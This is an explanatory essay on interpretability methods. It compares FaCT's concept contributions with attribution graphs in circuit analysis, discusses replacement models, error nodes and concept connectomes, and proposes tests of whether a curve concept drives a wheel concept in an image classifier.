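Their best evidence comes from a classifier trained to identify people's professions from text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession then rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the features changed the classifier's behaviour as one would expect from their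 names.

Ameisen and colleagues also made specific predictions. For the problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the graph doesn't predict the exact answer.

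Their broader checks show that the graphs predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first. They also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected, frozen version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. To change the model's answer, they often had to reverse the sign of features rather than set them to zero. They usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

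Some of these confirmations were also almost guaranteed. The researchers froze attention during their interventions, so suppressing a feature nearly always weakened the features directly connected to it. They acknowledge that only effects two or more steps away tested the graph.

FaCT's deletion test lets the network compute new cosines, so the outcome isn't guaranteed in this way. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured only the logit and accuracy. They derived the curve's contribution to the wheel algebraically and did not delete the curve to see whether the wheel concept became weaker.

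### Approximate models and error nodes

FaCT has an important advantage over circuit analysis because it makes its predictions from the same concepts that its explanations use. Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, which can work differently from the original. Without corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence. The corrections make the two models' outputs match on the chosen prompt, but their mechanisms can still differ.

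The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how the mechanisms can differ. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer that write directly to later layers. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer, the graph is wrong about that. Deleting a FaCT concept avoids this problem because it changes the model that makes the predictions.

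This answers the objection that FaCT is less rigorous than circuit analysis, but only for the layers that have an SAE. The B-cos layers between two SAEs are ordinary dense layers, and the curve's 2.9% contribution is the sum over every route through them. Two networks could have the same curves, wheels and 2.9%, but reach the wheel through different intermediate patterns. A transcoder breaks up the computation inside a layer, whereas an SAE breaks up only the vector at one point. One could combine the two approaches by replacing some of the B-cos layers with bias-free transcoders and using the resulting model to make predictions. That model would compute with its features and have fixed weights between some of them, but it might lose more accuracy than FaCT.

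Error nodes have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They keep the original model's output and show how much of it remains unexplained. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the next token, "telephone", could be traced to words in the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% could be traced to the prompt. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out why the model refused. Marks and colleagues found that removing the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupted their model, so the errors contain something the model depends on.

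FaCT has no error nodes because its later layers never receive the error. It can still contain parts that nobody understands, which appear as uninterpretable concepts or as concepts active in every image. A fair comparison with an attribution graph would count these concepts' contributions as unexplained too.

The table summarises the differences.

| | Input map | FaCT's concept contributions | Attribution graph |
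|---|---|---|---|
| Parts shown | Pixels or tokens | Concepts at chosen layers | Features, tokens and error nodes |
| What adds up | Contributions to an output | Contributions to a logit or a late concept | Edges into a feature, before its threshold |
| Frozen factors | Cosines, normalisation, attention | The same, plus which concepts are active | Normalisation and attention |
| Reconstruction error | None | Removed from the computation | Kept as error nodes |
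| Main interventions | Masking tokens | Deleting concepts and measuring logits and accuracy | Changing features and measuring later features and the output |
| Connections readable from weights alone | No | Only in special cases | Partly, for links that bypass attention |

### Concept graphs for images and text

Circuit analysis has also been applied to vision models. Ameisen and colleagues mention earlier work that found circuits of neurons that seemed to represent meaningful visual concepts. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) draws graphs of concepts instead of neurons. For a given class, a connectome shows the concepts that a trained image network has learned at each layer, with darker lines for larger contributions between layers. The method finds these concepts without a predefined list.

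Such a graph looks much like FaCT's school-bus trace, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that its concepts, like CRAFT's, belong to one class and the network doesn't compute with them. The connectome does, however, describe an existing network without replacing it. With either method, a line between two concepts is a hypothesis about a circuit until someone changes the first concept and measures the effect on the second.

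Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest extending FaCT to language, since B-cos layers and SAEs already work there, and using it to study whether editing concepts can steer a model. Frozen attention would be a bigger problem in text. If a FaCT model completed the sentence about Aunt Sally, we could divide its output exactly among concepts and still not know why it attended to her name.

### Testing the link from curves to wheels

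The curve concept contributes 2.9% of the wheel concept's activation in one photograph of a school bus. Six tests would help support a circuit claim based on this number.

1. **Delete the curve and measure the wheel.** The frozen map predicts a fall of 2.9%. The actual fall could be larger or smaller, because the cosines change. It could also be much larger at some positions because the SAE keeps only the strongest concepts. If the wheel has a value of 1.02 and the strongest excluded concept has 1.00, losing 0.03 is enough to push the wheel out, and its activation there drops to zero. Repeating the test with other early concepts would show whether larger contributions go with larger falls.
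2. **Use other photographs.** The link should also appear for vans, jeeps and golf carts, with the same sign. Photographs of arches, which have curves but no wheels, would show what else the wheel concept needs. Adding the curve concept to pictures of buses with hidden wheels would test whether it can raise the wheel concept's activation.
3. **Follow the effect to the logit.** Researchers could delete the curve twice, once letting the wheel concept change and once holding it at its original value. If the school-bus logit falls by 0.5 in the first run and 0.3 in the second, a fall of 0.2 passes through the wheel.
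4. **Test the circuit as a whole.** Keeping a chosen set of early concepts and setting the others to their average values should leave the wheel concept active on wheels, and doing the reverse should weaken it. The set would probably have to be large. If every early concept contributed 2.9%, it would take 28 of them to reach 80% of the wheel's activation.
5. **Change the picture.** If the names are right, replacing the round wheels with square ones should weaken the curve concept first and the wheel concept as a result. Changing only the colour of the tyres should affect the curve much less.
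6. **Retrain the SAEs.** A similar link between similar concepts should appear when the SAEs start from different random weights.
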